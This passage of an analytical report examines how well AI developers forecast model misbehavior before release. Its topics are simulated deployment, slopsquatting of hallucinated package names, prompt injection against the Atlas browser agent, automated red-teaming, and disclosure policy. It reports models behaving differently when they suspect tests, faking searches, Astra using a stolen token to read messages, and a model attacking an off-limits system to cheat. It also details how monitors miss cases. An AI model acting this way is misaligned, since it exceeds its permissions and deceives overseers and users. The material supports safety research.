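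Ordinary safety tests can't give such a rate, because people choose the prompts to be difficult. Models also recognize many of these prompts as tests and may behave differently as a result. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, but almost 100% of the traditional tests.

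Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) report the full study in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They made forecasts for GPT-5.4 without knowing the results, and simulated the releases of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact. The median error across all these forecasts was a factor of 1.5, so if a behavior really occurred 30 times per 100,000 answers, a typical forecast would be 20 or 45.

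The table shows six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 answers.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
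| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method's best result is in the first row, where the rate more than tripled and the forecast was off by only 4%. Its worst is in the last row, where the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. OpenAI says the largest errors can be roughly ten times the typical error.

Fifteen of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the real rate. The other five were all too low, which is the more dangerous error for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

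### Did the simulation beat simpler forecasts?

The simplest forecast is that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, that forecast would have been within a factor of two of the actual rate for 13 of the 20 behaviors, and off by a factor of about five at worst. Williams and colleagues compared it with the simulation, using a statistical score they had chosen in advance, and the simulation was no better on average (p = 0.66).

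The simulation did better where the rates changed a lot. It gave the better forecast for eight of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. But developers don't know beforehand which rates will change that much, so they can't use the simulation only for those behaviors.

OpenAI emphasizes a different comparison, between the simulation and the difficult prompts it normally uses to test new models. Over the three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them (92%) and the difficult prompts for seven (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were for extremism, where they produced no failures in any model and so predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right for nine of ten changes and the difficult prompts for seven. Also, nine of the 13 changes came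 from the two releases that the researchers simulated after release.

The researchers registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on April 20, a day before they first looked at the results. The published figures come from the second set. The researchers couldn't have fitted these forecasts to the results, but the conversations they were predicting had taken place between March 12 and 26, so the forecasts were registered too late to serve as a warning. The first set was early enough, but it showed no statistically significant advantage over either simpler method (p = 0.64 against the old rates and 0.13 against the difficult prompts).

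One forecast published at the time was fairly accurate. In the GPT-5.4 system card, the safety report released with the model, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of answers would comply with its harassment policy, which leaves 46.6 violations per 100,000. The study later measured 63.4 per 100,000, although the two figures may not count violations in exactly the same way.

Most of the large errors seem to come from the simulation rather than from changes in what people ask. Williams and colleagues checked this by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The replay should have reproduced the real rates, but it often didn't. If it had, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since changed the software, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives a median error of 1.2 for the same kind of check on GPT-5.5.

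These changes also prevented a second test of the method. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) had forecast harassment in about 0.056% of conversation turns, while warning that the estimates were experimental and sometimes significantly biased. By July, OpenAI said it couldn't fairly compare those forecasts with real traffic, because the new software measured the rates differently. It promised to prioritize such comparisons in future. OpenAI also predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40% with GPT-5.6 Sol, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, but judged that rate low enough and released the model.

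### Would it find a failure nobody had thought of?

Counting known kinds of failure is easier than noticing a new one. To find new ones, an automated audit searches the replayed answers for misbehavior that isn't on the list. Williams and colleagues report one success, the pretend searches in the last row of the table. These first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit found them in a simulation of that release. But the researchers ran the simulation after the release, so users had already met the problem. It was also unusually common, which made it easier to find.

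An audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new behaviors, but it could have missed many rare ones. The researchers assumed that the audit would catch any new behavior that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations, so they rule out only new behaviors more common than about one in 35,000.

OpenAI tested a related weakness in the monitor it uses on its employees' coding agents. It removed one known category of misbehavior at a time from the monitor's instructions and checked whether the monitor still caught it. The monitor still flagged 95% of severe cases, but it rated fewer than half of them as severe. Human reviewers mainly read the cases rated severe, so they might not have seen the rest.

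### Why this doesn't forecast attacks

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's reported volume, a failure at that rate would still happen about 12,500 times a day. To catch rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest that later versions could include more risky conversations and correct for the imbalance, or use methods such as the tail extrapolation of Jones and colleagues.

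A larger sample would still come from past users, who differ from future attackers. The study used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and all traffic from programs that connect to the models directly. An attacker has good reason to use one of these excluded routes. Attackers will also adapt to the new model, while any jailbreaks in the old conversations were aimed at its predecessor.

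An attacker can also try again after a refusal, but the simulation produces only one answer per conversation. OpenAI says simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve its early forecasts. That is reassuring for forecasts about ordinary users, who mostly aren't trying to defeat the safeguards.

The method might work better for the invented package names discussed earlier, because the victims there are ordinary users, whose past questions are a good guide to their future ones. A developer could replay real coding conversations with a new model and check whether each package it recommends exists. This would show which nonexistent names users are likely to see most often, before an attacker could query the model. Churilov had to rely on an old set of test questions instead. None of the 20 behaviors covers such names, but OpenAI says the technique could measure any property of a deployed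 model.

### What outsiders can do without the data

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million chats recorded between April 2023 and May 2024. Users got free access to older ChatGPT models in return for agreeing to let their conversations be released. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these chats with each of three newer models. Their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

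Replaying WildChat chats also revealed a failure specific to one model. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report that GPT-5.1 produced pretend searches about as often in the replayed chats as in real use, although the original chats came from much older models.

The old chats are a much worse guide to how agents behave. About two thirds of the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. For six behaviors involving tools and longer tasks, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as for the others. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all eight kinds of misalignment they tracked, which include those six. They presumably calculated the two averages differently, so the figure of 37 suggests that the method fails for agents but isn't a reliable measure of how badly.

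An outsider also needs access to the new model. Unless the developer grants it early, the outsider can't start the replay until release day, when attackers can start too.

### Coding agents and the order of events

Replaying an agent's work is harder because the agent edits files and contacts other systems, which an untested model shouldn't do for real. OpenAI therefore has another model imitate those systems' responses. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies this method to 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. The monitor flagged severe misbehavior in 34 of Astra's replays and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In one of the flagged replays, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read messages without permission.

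Astra may have behaved better partly because it suspected it was being tested. This suspicion appeared in its reasoning in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model's reasoning included such a suspicion, Astra still had 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This strengthens the comparison between the models, but Astra's rate of severe flags in real work could still be higher than the simulation suggests, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

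Developers have sometimes built tests for agents only after seeing them fail. In its account of safety for long-running models, OpenAI says it paused internal use of a new model after several incidents, then built tests from the failures it had seen. Its staff found those failures before the public could, but they did so by using the model rather than by forecasting.

In another example, described in the Astra card, OpenAI built a test after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The test gave a model very hard hacking problems and a chance to cheat by attacking a nearby system that was off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra did so in none. A similar test before the incident might have given a warning.

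The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, based its test of Astra on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects. Everything in the test was simulated. When the instructions didn't say whether internet access was allowed, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. With a more explicit ban, it did so in 2 of 500. AISI found that Astra could still fail this way even though OpenAI had found no attacks in its own test. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected its behavior.

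### The automated attacker for Atlas

OpenAI has also tried to find attacks before outsiders do. Its Atlas browser, launched in October 2025, includes an agent that reads web pages, clicks, and types on the user's behalf. The main threat to such an agent is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email.

Outsiders quickly found weaknesses. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) reports that several researchers manipulated the agent with hidden text after the launch. By October 23, Fortune (2025) had quoted Simon Willison, who wrote that the main defense seemed to be expecting users to watch everything the agent did.

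Two months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described a model trained to search for prompt injections. OpenAI uses the attacks the model finds to retrain the Atlas agent, and had already sent a retrained version to all Atlas users. OpenAI said the search had found strategies that did not appear in its human testing or in outside reports.

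The post gives no dates or total for these findings and doesn't say whether anyone later saw the same strategies in a real attack, so outsiders can't calculate a lead time or a hit rate. The strategies' absence from outside reports is weak evidence that OpenAI was first, because criminals don't usually publish their methods. According to Tech Digest, an OpenAI spokesperson declined to say whether the new measures had measurably reduced successful attacks.

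Eriksen, who registered react-codeshift, told Nolan that automated searches can catch obvious failures, but that agents will remain vulnerable until there are much clearer limits on what they may do and whose instructions they follow.

### Later disclosures

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes a stronger automated attacker. Against GPT-5.1, the attacker succeeded in 84% of a set of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. It also developed attacks on a simulated copy of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, then achieved all three of its goals against the real one. The simulation correctly predicted that the live system would fail, but this doesn't show that a criminal would have found the same attack.

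The post also names a type of attack, "Fake Chain-of-Thought", that an early version of GPT-Red discovered. It worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI doesn't say when it discovered the attack, but it says it trained GPT-Red's predecessors over the previous six months, and people had been using GPT-5.1 since November 2025. OpenAI therefore probably found this weakness after the model was public, which would have left attackers some time to find it first, though it is unknown whether any did.

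OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol on GPT-Red's attacks, so the model's resistance to GPT-Red is weak evidence of how well it resists other attackers. Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI systems, ran a more informative test using 1,810 prompt injections from its own competitions. According to OpenAI, Gray Swan estimated a success rate of 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against the next model, Astra, allowing 15 attempts per scenario. Training on attacks found internally may explain part of this improvement, but the two models differ in many other ways.

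No developer, including Anthropic and Google, appears to have published both the date it found an attack and the date the same attack first appeared outside the company. Such pairs of dates are hard to collect partly because a good fix can prevent the second. If OpenAI finds an attack in March and blocks it in April, criminals may never use it against ChatGPT.

A developer could address this problem in two ways. It could search its older traffic for each attack it finds, which would show whether somebody had used the attack earlier. It could also watch for the attack against other companies' models, which may still be vulnerable. OpenAI says it already looks for attacks across its services, so it may have the records for the first check.

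## Does publishing a forecast help attackers?

Publishing a forecast probably helps attackers a little, but nobody has measured how much. The only direct test compared invented package names that had become public with similar names that had not, and it showed no sign that publication led to more registrations. However, the test was too small to detect a doubling or tripling. A better reason to expect limited harm is that an attacker can rebuild most of such a list for between $10 and about $1,000.

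The argument for secrecy is that a published list lets attackers skip the first step of slopsquatting, which is finding out which package names models suggest. Registering a package is free, so a reader could try every name on a short list in an afternoon. Blocking most of the dangerous names would not be enough, because an attacker needs only one that still works.

That imbalance is also a reason to share the list. An attacker needs only a few good names and can find them by querying a model. Defenders need the complete list, and they include registries, model developers and the many companies that filter which packages their programmers install. A researcher can write to two registries, but not to every company. If the list stays secret, attackers who query the models will know names that most defenders have never seen.

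### The list that became public by mistake

On April 29, 2026, Churilov privately sent PyPI's security team and the company Socket the names that all five models in the study had invented, to give them time before anything became public. The next day, Churilov accidentally uploaded the full list to the study's public GitHub code repository. A copy also went into an open research archive.

Churilov noticed the mistake on July 23 and deleted the list from the current version of the repository in August. But the list stayed until November 7 in the archive and in the repository's history, where anyone can look up old versions. By then people had downloaded the archived copy 20 times. Somebody also made a public copy of the repository on July 26, and that copy still contains the list.

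The mistake allowed a comparison between invented names that had been public for six months and others that had never been published. If publication attracts registrations, people should have registered more of the public names.

Churilov planned this comparison in writing on November 7, before looking up any of the names in the live registries. Planning ahead makes it harder to pick a comparison for its convenient answer. The plan was stored on Churilov's own computer, so the only evidence for its date is Churilov's word. A public log lists 20 later changes and additions. According to the log, 19 of them came before Churilov had seen a result for any group.

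The published group was the 104 names that all five models had invented. Earlier versions of the paper had also printed 13 of these, some from May 16 and the rest from June 11. The other 91 had appeared only in the leaked list. For the main comparison, Churilov used the 128 unpublished names that exactly four of the five models had invented, because those were shared by almost as many models.

Short or common names may attract registrations whether or not anyone publishes them. Churilov therefore sorted the names by length and by how often the models had produced them, and kept only the categories that contained both published and unpublished names. This left 87 published names and 101 unpublished ones.

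People had registered none of the 87 published names and two of the 101 unpublished ones. A difference this small could easily be chance (p = 0.50), and the other planned comparisons led to the same conclusion.

### How large an effect could the test have missed?

With groups this small, the test had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if publication raised the share of names registered from 1% to about 10.5%. If publication had doubled the share from 1% to 2%, the chance that nobody registered any of the 87 names would still have been 17% (0.98⁸⁷), and one or two registrations would not have looked unusual either. Detecting a doubling reliably would take about 2,300 names in each group, roughly the number Churilov found in the entire study.

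Churilov also gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference in registration rates, from 6.9 percentage points lower among the published names to 2.5 points higher, and concludes that this rules out larger increases. I think this makes the result sound more precise than it is, because the interval depends heavily on the two registrations in the comparison group. People registered 1.1% of all 2,178 unpublished names. They registered none of the 87 published names, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%, nearly four times as high.

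Registry rules weaken the test further. PyPI's rules allowed registration of only about a third of the names Churilov reported. If that share also held for the 76 PyPI names among the 87, an attacker could have registered about 26 of them, plus at most 11 on npm. Finding no registrations among those 37 names is compatible with a registration rate of up to about 9%. Nobody has reported how many of the comparison names could be registered, so the share may have differed between the two groups.

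The list also got very little attention. Churilov had not announced it, and perhaps none of the 20 downloads were by attackers. This test can't show what would happen if security news sites linked to such a list and many more people read it.

The 13 names printed in the paper probably had a larger audience than the leaked list. Somebody registered one of them 47 days after the paper first printed it. That name doesn't appear in the main result because its category contained no name from the comparison group. The package was empty when Churilov checked it, but the owner could still add code, so the registration is weak evidence either way.

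Anyone could get all the unpublished names by querying the models, so the test measured what publication adds to querying. Researchers need to know this when deciding whether to publish. A stronger test would choose at random which names to publish, but researchers could do that responsibly only if the registries agreed to inspect any new package that used one of the names before letting people install it.

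### What it costs to rebuild a list

Churilov's model queries cost $1,160, mostly for Anthropic's two models ($629) and Google's ($427). The 39,969 answers from DeepSeek V3.2 cost $11.11 and contained all 104 shared names, since a shared name is one that every model invented.

An attacker who bought only the DeepSeek answers would not know which names the other models also invented. But each shared name appeared an average of about five times per model, so sorting one model's names by frequency would move many of the shared names toward the top.

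The attacker wouldn't have to design anything either, because the questions and Churilov's code are public. Looking up names in the registries is free, and Churilov's two rounds of checks took about two and a half hours in total.

A second run would miss many of the names that came up only once but would probably recover most of the common ones. Keeping the list secret therefore mainly protects the rare names, which are the least useful to an attacker. A rebuilt list would also reflect current models, whereas a published one goes out of date as developers replace their models.

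A finished list is still more useful than raw answers. Churilov's earlier method produced 3,445 candidate names, and checking them against the live registries and their rules reduced these to 2,282. The rejected third included fragments of file paths, names that no registry would accept, and packages that already existed. This cleaning probably helps attackers less than it helps defenders, because a registry will refuse an attacker's attempt to register an invalid or taken name, while a defender who watches a useless name may never find out.

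The ranking is more valuable to an attacker than the names alone, because names picked at random would mostly be ones that users rarely see. Unit 42 similarly ranks a domain as especially valuable to attackers if a model produces it even at a low temperature, or if different models produce it for the same prompt. An attacker can work out either ranking by running more queries, so publishing it saves them time and money but reveals nothing they couldn't have found themselves.

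Querying a model can't reveal which names a registry will accept. An attacker could find out by trying to register them, but each successful registration creates a public record that a defender may notice. A forecast that marked which names the registry will accept would remove that risk, so those markings are the part most worth keeping private.

Forecasts of flaws in code are also cheap to rebuild. Kordonsky and colleagues spent between $5.40 (Grok) and $148 (Claude 4.5 Opus) on each lookup table. Anyone could make a similar table for about that much, whether or not they had published theirs.

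Forecasts of how often safeguards fail are the safest to publish, because they give an attacker a rate but no query to copy. Publishing a working jailbreak is riskier, because a reader can use it immediately.

### What researchers have released

Researchers have made quite different choices about what to publish, as the table shows for four studies.

| Study | Open to everyone | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
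| Spracklen and colleagues | Questions and code | List of invented names and detailed results, available to verified researchers on request |
| Churilov | Code and summary results | Raw model answers, available to verified researchers on request |
| Unit 42 | Method and partly hidden domains | Full domains on request; findings shared with the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group |
| Kordonsky and colleagues | Code and examples of predicted flaws | No ready-made method for attacking particular websites |

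Earlier versions of Churilov's paper printed 18 names from the list, but version 4 prints none that an outsider could register. Its examples of invented packages all begin with an npm prefix that already belongs to somebody, and only the owner of a prefix can publish under it. Readers can see real mistakes that models made without getting a name they could misuse.

Unit 42's approach is harder to assess. The domains it partly hides already have owners, most of them attackers, so hiding them can't stop anyone from registering them. Hiding them does stop other defenders from blocking the full domains, unless those defenders ask for them or belong to the alliance. Unit 42 has not published its watchlist of unregistered domains. Secrecy could do more good there, but its parent company also has a commercial reason to keep the list private.

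Kordonsky and colleagues acknowledge that their method could make it easier to find flaws in AI-written websites. They argue that it helps defenders more than attackers, and note that they tested no live websites belonging to other people and reported only standard types of flaw that common scanners already look for. Their argument seems reasonable, since an attacker would probably check a login page for missing limits on password attempts anyway. But an attacker would be unlikely to guess most invented package names without a model.

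Other researchers have been more open. Raj and Sahu print ten invented package names that did not exist on PyPI when they checked. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), a study of invented packages for the programming language Rust, offers its tasks, prompts, scripts and result files for public download. If the result files include the invented names, an attacker can get them without running any queries.

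The evidence so far suggests that it is best to publish the method, the totals and harmless examples, and to send the names privately to people who can block them. Withholding the names loses little, because other researchers can rebuild the list, and it denies attackers a ready-made ranking. But private sharing depends on how well it is arranged. The one list known to have leaked came from a researcher who was trying to keep it private. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper also stated that the raw answers were in a restricted-access archive, when they had never been put there.

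### A list that attackers can't rebuild

Registries could make a better list of likely targets than any researcher. When a programmer or AI agent tries to install a package that doesn't exist, the registry's server returns a "not found" error and can record the name. Counting these failed requests would show which missing packages people and agents try to install. A researcher who queries models learns only which names the models suggest, and can't query the private models that some companies run.

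The log would be equally useful to an attacker, because it lists only names that people have already tried to install. It could also expose companies that have done nothing wrong with AI. Many companies have private packages, and a badly configured computer may look for one on the public registry. An attacker who saw that request in the log could register the package's name publicly and wait for the computer to request it again.

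The case for secrecy is much stronger for the registry's log of failed requests than for a list of names collected from models, because an outsider can't reproduce the log at any price without access to the registry's servers. The registry could also act on the most common names without sharing them. To help researchers, it could publish summary statistics, such as the share of failed requests that match names invented by models.

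### What happens when researchers publish ordinary software flaws

Security researchers face the same choice when they find an ordinary software flaw, and there is more evidence about the results. Usually the finder tells the software's maker privately, waits for a patch, and then publishes the details. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes them immediately.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed through a more limited process. After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of the possible targets, and the first attack was more likely on any given day. The total volume of attacks did not change, because attacks came earlier but the flaw also stopped being useful to attackers sooner.

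Publishing a forecast can reduce its main benefit, which is lead time. For example, a forecast might give a registry 50 days to block a name before an attacker registers it. If publishing the name leads the attacker to register it after 10 days, the registry loses 40 of those days. A registry that could block the name within a day would still have time, but a company that reviews its blocklist once a month might not.

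Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, studied how attacks change when somebody publishes a flaw or a patch. According to Mosk's summary of this work in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), publishing either one raises the frequency of attacks in the short run. A patch can have this effect because it shows attackers what was wrong, and many users are slow to install it.

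The largest reported increase comes from a 2012 study of 18 flaws that attackers were using before they were disclosed. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) reports that the volume of attacks in that study rose by up to 100,000 times after disclosure. Those flaws were already known to be worth attacking, whereas most invented names have never attracted an attacker.

Mosk's own results suggest that publishing more flaws doesn't always lead to more attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large US companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding software flaws. The companies' total disclosures then rose by two thirds or more, but attackers exploited about 6.5 of each month's newly disclosed flaws within three months, both before and after the companies got access. Mosk also compared these companies with 26 other large companies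 outside China that did not yet have the model, and found no significant change in the number of flaws that attackers exploited.

The extra flaws seem to have been about as attractive to attackers as earlier ones. A widely used scoring system rated the two groups about equally likely to be exploited, although its early scores depend partly on how dangerous a flaw looks. Public code for exploiting the companies' flaws also grew roughly in line with disclosures. Mosk suggests that attackers can use only a limited number of flaws at a time and choose the most profitable.

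If that is right, a longer list of invented names might not lead to more attacks either. But registering a package takes much less time than exploiting a flaw in a complicated program. The person behind the npm flood of August 2026 published hundreds of packages in two days, so attackers' limited capacity probably protects invented names less than it protects ordinary software.

Exploitation is rare, so Mosk's test can rule out a doubling in the number of exploited flaws but not a moderate increase. The companies also fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, so the result may not apply to information published without a fix.

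Studies of how quickly attackers react depend on the dates when attacks began, which are often unreliable. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy collected public exploitation dates for 3,756 flaws and found that 1,041 of them fell on days when a catalog had added or imported a large batch of old entries. Those are the dates of the catalog updates, and the attacks may have begun years earlier. Registration dates for packages and domains are much more reliable, so with enough invented names, researchers could measure the effect of publishing them more precisely than the effect of publishing flaws.

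### When there is no single patch

Comparing invented names to ordinary software flaws probably overstates the danger of publishing them. Finding a new flaw in a well-tested program has traditionally taken a skilled person weeks, so publishing it gave most attackers something they could not have found themselves. But an attacker can find invented names with someone else's code for a few dollars. The attacker must also register a name before using it, and defenders can see the registration.

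Blocking a package name can also work better than a patch, because users don't have to update anything. Once a registry prohibits the name, nobody can install an attacker's package under it from that registry, so a researcher can publish the name with little risk. But current models will keep generating other nonexistent names, and later models may generate new ones, so there is no single date when the whole problem is fixed.

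Waiting for a fix is much less practical for flaws in AI-written code. An AI developer can train its next model to write code that limits login attempts, but this doesn't fix websites that earlier models built. Each owner has to find and repair the flaw, and many may not know which model wrote their code. A researcher who waited for every owner to do this before publishing a table of likely flaws would probably never publish it, and owners would have one less way to learn what to check.

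## Who can act on a forecast, and who has?

A forecast prevents an attack only if somebody uses it to change a model, block a name or stop an installation. Model developers, registries, brand owners, security companies and the people who install software can each do some of this. Few have used forecasts, partly because they disagree about who should act on them.

### Making the model search first

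The simplest fix is to have the model look a name up before using it. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, measured how much this helps with GitHub repositories. A repository's address contains the owner's name and the project's name, but people usually give a coding assistant only the project's name, so the assistant has to fill in the owner. Working from memory, six models got the owner wrong in 92.4% of answers about ten recent projects and 0.9% of answers about five projects from 2018 or earlier.

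The researchers then sent 1,500 requests about five projects to Cursor CLI, a coding assistant that can search the web, running it with three models. It produced a usable address 1,381 times. When the assistant searched first, 93.4% of the addresses were correct, compared with 0.9% when it didn't. This wasn't a controlled experiment, because the models chose when to search, but they did almost as badly on recent projects when they had no search tool. Searching would make much less difference for older projects, which are in the models' training data.

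The assistant skipped the search in 32% of the runs that produced an address, and small changes in the wording of the request affected how often it searched. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never searched when told to "clone" (copy) one of the projects, but it searched in 80% of runs when asked to print the command for cloning it. Gemini 3 Flash searched in 95% of runs when told to clone the project and in 10% when asked for the command. The search rate also depended on the application. Google's Gemini CLI searched in only about 15% of runs on the ten recent projects, and 82% of the addresses it produced were wrong. Spira and colleagues therefore recommend building the search into the tool that fetches the repository, so that the model can't skip it. The company that makes the application can do this even if another company makes the model.

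Requiring a search would still leave some errors. All three models gave the wrong address about half the time for one project that shared its name with others, even with the wording that otherwise worked best. More importantly, the 93.4% success rate was measured with nobody trying to mislead the assistant. The researchers had not registered any of the wrong addresses for this experiment, but a real attacker could publish a convincing page for the search to find.

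Sometimes the pages an agent consults already contain the wrong name. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* describes researchers who examined 8,265 files that websites publish to guide AI systems. They found that 120 of the files referred to packages or domains nobody had registered. They registered a handful of the names and uploaded packages that would contact their server when run. Within an hour, a computer at one of the 500 largest US companies had contacted it, and a few dozen more followed. According to their records, coding agents, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex, were involved in the installations. Because the names came from the websites, an agent that checked a site's own documentation would have found the same mistake there.

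Some agents already check package names. According to TrendAI's *Slopsquatting*, an undated article from a security company, Claude Code searches the web to see whether a package is available, and Codex CLI runs its code and uses failed imports to weed out packages that don't exist. Codex CLI's method stops working once an attacker registers the name, because the import then succeeds and the attacker's code has already run. No developer appears to have announced that its agent must check every name before installing a package.

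### Training the invented names away

A developer can also try to remove the habit from the model. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, did this with a training loop called Adaptive Unlearning. The model answers coding questions, and a program looks up each package it names in a saved copy of PyPI's list. Training then makes the listed names more likely and the missing ones less likely. When a question stops producing invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and the loop continues. The training minimizes

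L = L(real names) + 1.25 · L(invented names) + L(everything else)

The first term penalizes the model for giving real package names a low probability, and the second penalizes it for giving invented names a high probability. The third keeps the rest of the answer close to what the model would have written before this training. When the researchers left out the third term in an early version, the model's coding got much worse.

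In a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of packages that did not exist fell from 21.2% to 2.6%, while the average score on coding tests rose from 67.0% to 68.6%. In a 16-billion-parameter model, the share fell from 27.8% to 6.1%, but the coding score also fell, from 77.4% to 73.2%. A simpler method that only made invented names less likely cut the larger model's share to 13.8% with almost no loss in coding ability, so a developer may have to choose between fewer invented names and better code.

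The test was fairly easy. The researchers trained the models on 20 questions, chosen because the models had invented packages in response, and tested them on 40 rewordings of the same tasks. The results show that the training carries over to new wordings, but not that it carries over to new tasks. The training also changed the models more than the paper's summary suggests. For the smaller model, the KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities moved, was 0.08 on ordinary code and 1.42 on questions about packages, but 0.99 on general instructions. The researchers tested only coding ability, so how the shift in its responses to general instructions affected the model is unknown.

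An attacker could exploit the method. If somebody registers an invented name before the developer saves the list, the training treats the name as real and makes the model recommend it *more* often. Nothing in the loop would reveal the mistake, so Spracklen and colleagues say that developers must first audit the list for such packages. Although one poisoned name could reach everyone who uses the model, the problem seems to be rare. People registered about 1% of Churilov's invented names within six months, and only one of those packages is known to have carried malware.

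An older list would leave out recent attacks, but it would also teach the model that new, legitimate packages don't exist. Keeping dated forecasts would work better. If a developer recorded that its model had invented a name in April and somebody registered that name in June, the developer could inspect the package before training on it. It could also put doubtful names in the "everything else" group, so that training neither promotes nor suppresses them.

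The researchers lacked the resources to retrain all the parameters of a leading model. A large developer could do so, but none appears to have reported training a model not to invent package names in this way.

### What the package registries did

A registry can protect the users of every model at once by blocking a name, because nobody can then install an attacker's package under it. In April 2026, Churilov gave PyPI the chance to do this by sending its security team the names that all five models had invented. Churilov also sent the names to Socket, which analyzes packages but doesn't run a registry.

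PyPI replied that its list of prohibited names and its spelling rules left 41 of the names open to registration, but did not say which. Socket reviewed the 18 npm names and found 12 open. Of the other six, four were the Ember names, one was already a published package, and npm was holding the last one after removing malware. Churilov could not find a suitable way to tell npm, because its security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports and its support site sent people to a bug bounty program that wasn't designed for academic findings.

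Churilov doesn't say whether PyPI later prohibited the 41 names, so it isn't clear whether the disclosure prevented anything. It did produce the best available evidence of which names an attacker could use.

Prohibiting a name takes a registry almost no work, but it may prevent a legitimate project from using the name later. A registry could instead hold new packages with forecast names until somebody has inspected them. People registered 22 of the 1,746 Python names on Churilov's full list in about six months, so PyPI would have had to inspect roughly one package every nine days. A much longer list would be harder to manage. Across PyPI and npm, people registered 25 of Churilov's 2,282 names. At that rate, the 205,474 names from the 2024 study would give the two registries about 2,250 packages to inspect in six months. By comparison, PyPI's small team handled a little over 2,000 malware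 reports in all of 2025.

The measures PyPI has announced since the summer 2025 spam campaign apply to accounts rather than project names. PyPI learned of the campaign 12 days after the first empty projects appeared, and then blocked the email provider the spammer had used. It has since started checking the reputation of email addresses, which allowed it to readmit Outlook users. These checks make it harder to create hundreds of accounts, but an attacker needs only one account to register an invented name.

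PyPI also noticed that many of the empty projects might be named after commands that popular packages install, which can differ from the package names. The huggingface-cli package that Lanyado registered had such a name. A registry could collect these command names from the packages it already hosts, without querying a model, and reserve any that nobody has claimed.

npm's malware scan looks at what a package contains, not at whether models invented its name, and the flood of August 2026 came only weeks after GitHub announced it.

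### Can volunteers register the names first?

Registering a package is free, so anyone can claim an invented name before an attacker does. In spring 2026, volunteers calling themselves SquatGuard did this on PyPI with names beginning with "mcp-", a prefix taken from a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. On one package's page, SquatGuard states that it registered the name defensively and that an AI may have invented it. SquatGuard updated another of its packages on May 4 (PyPI, 2026).

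Most people who replied to the volunteers' announcement on a Python forum, *Slopsquatting for the common good*, were critical. One person who had tried something similar advised them to ask PyPI's administrators to prohibit the names instead, because mass registration breaks PyPI's rules. A moderator explains in the forum thread *PEP 541* that, under those rules, a package that is empty or does nothing counts as name squatting and is invalid. Another critic pointed out that legitimate projects would now have to ask the volunteers for a name, and that an attacker could try to persuade the volunteers to hand one over.

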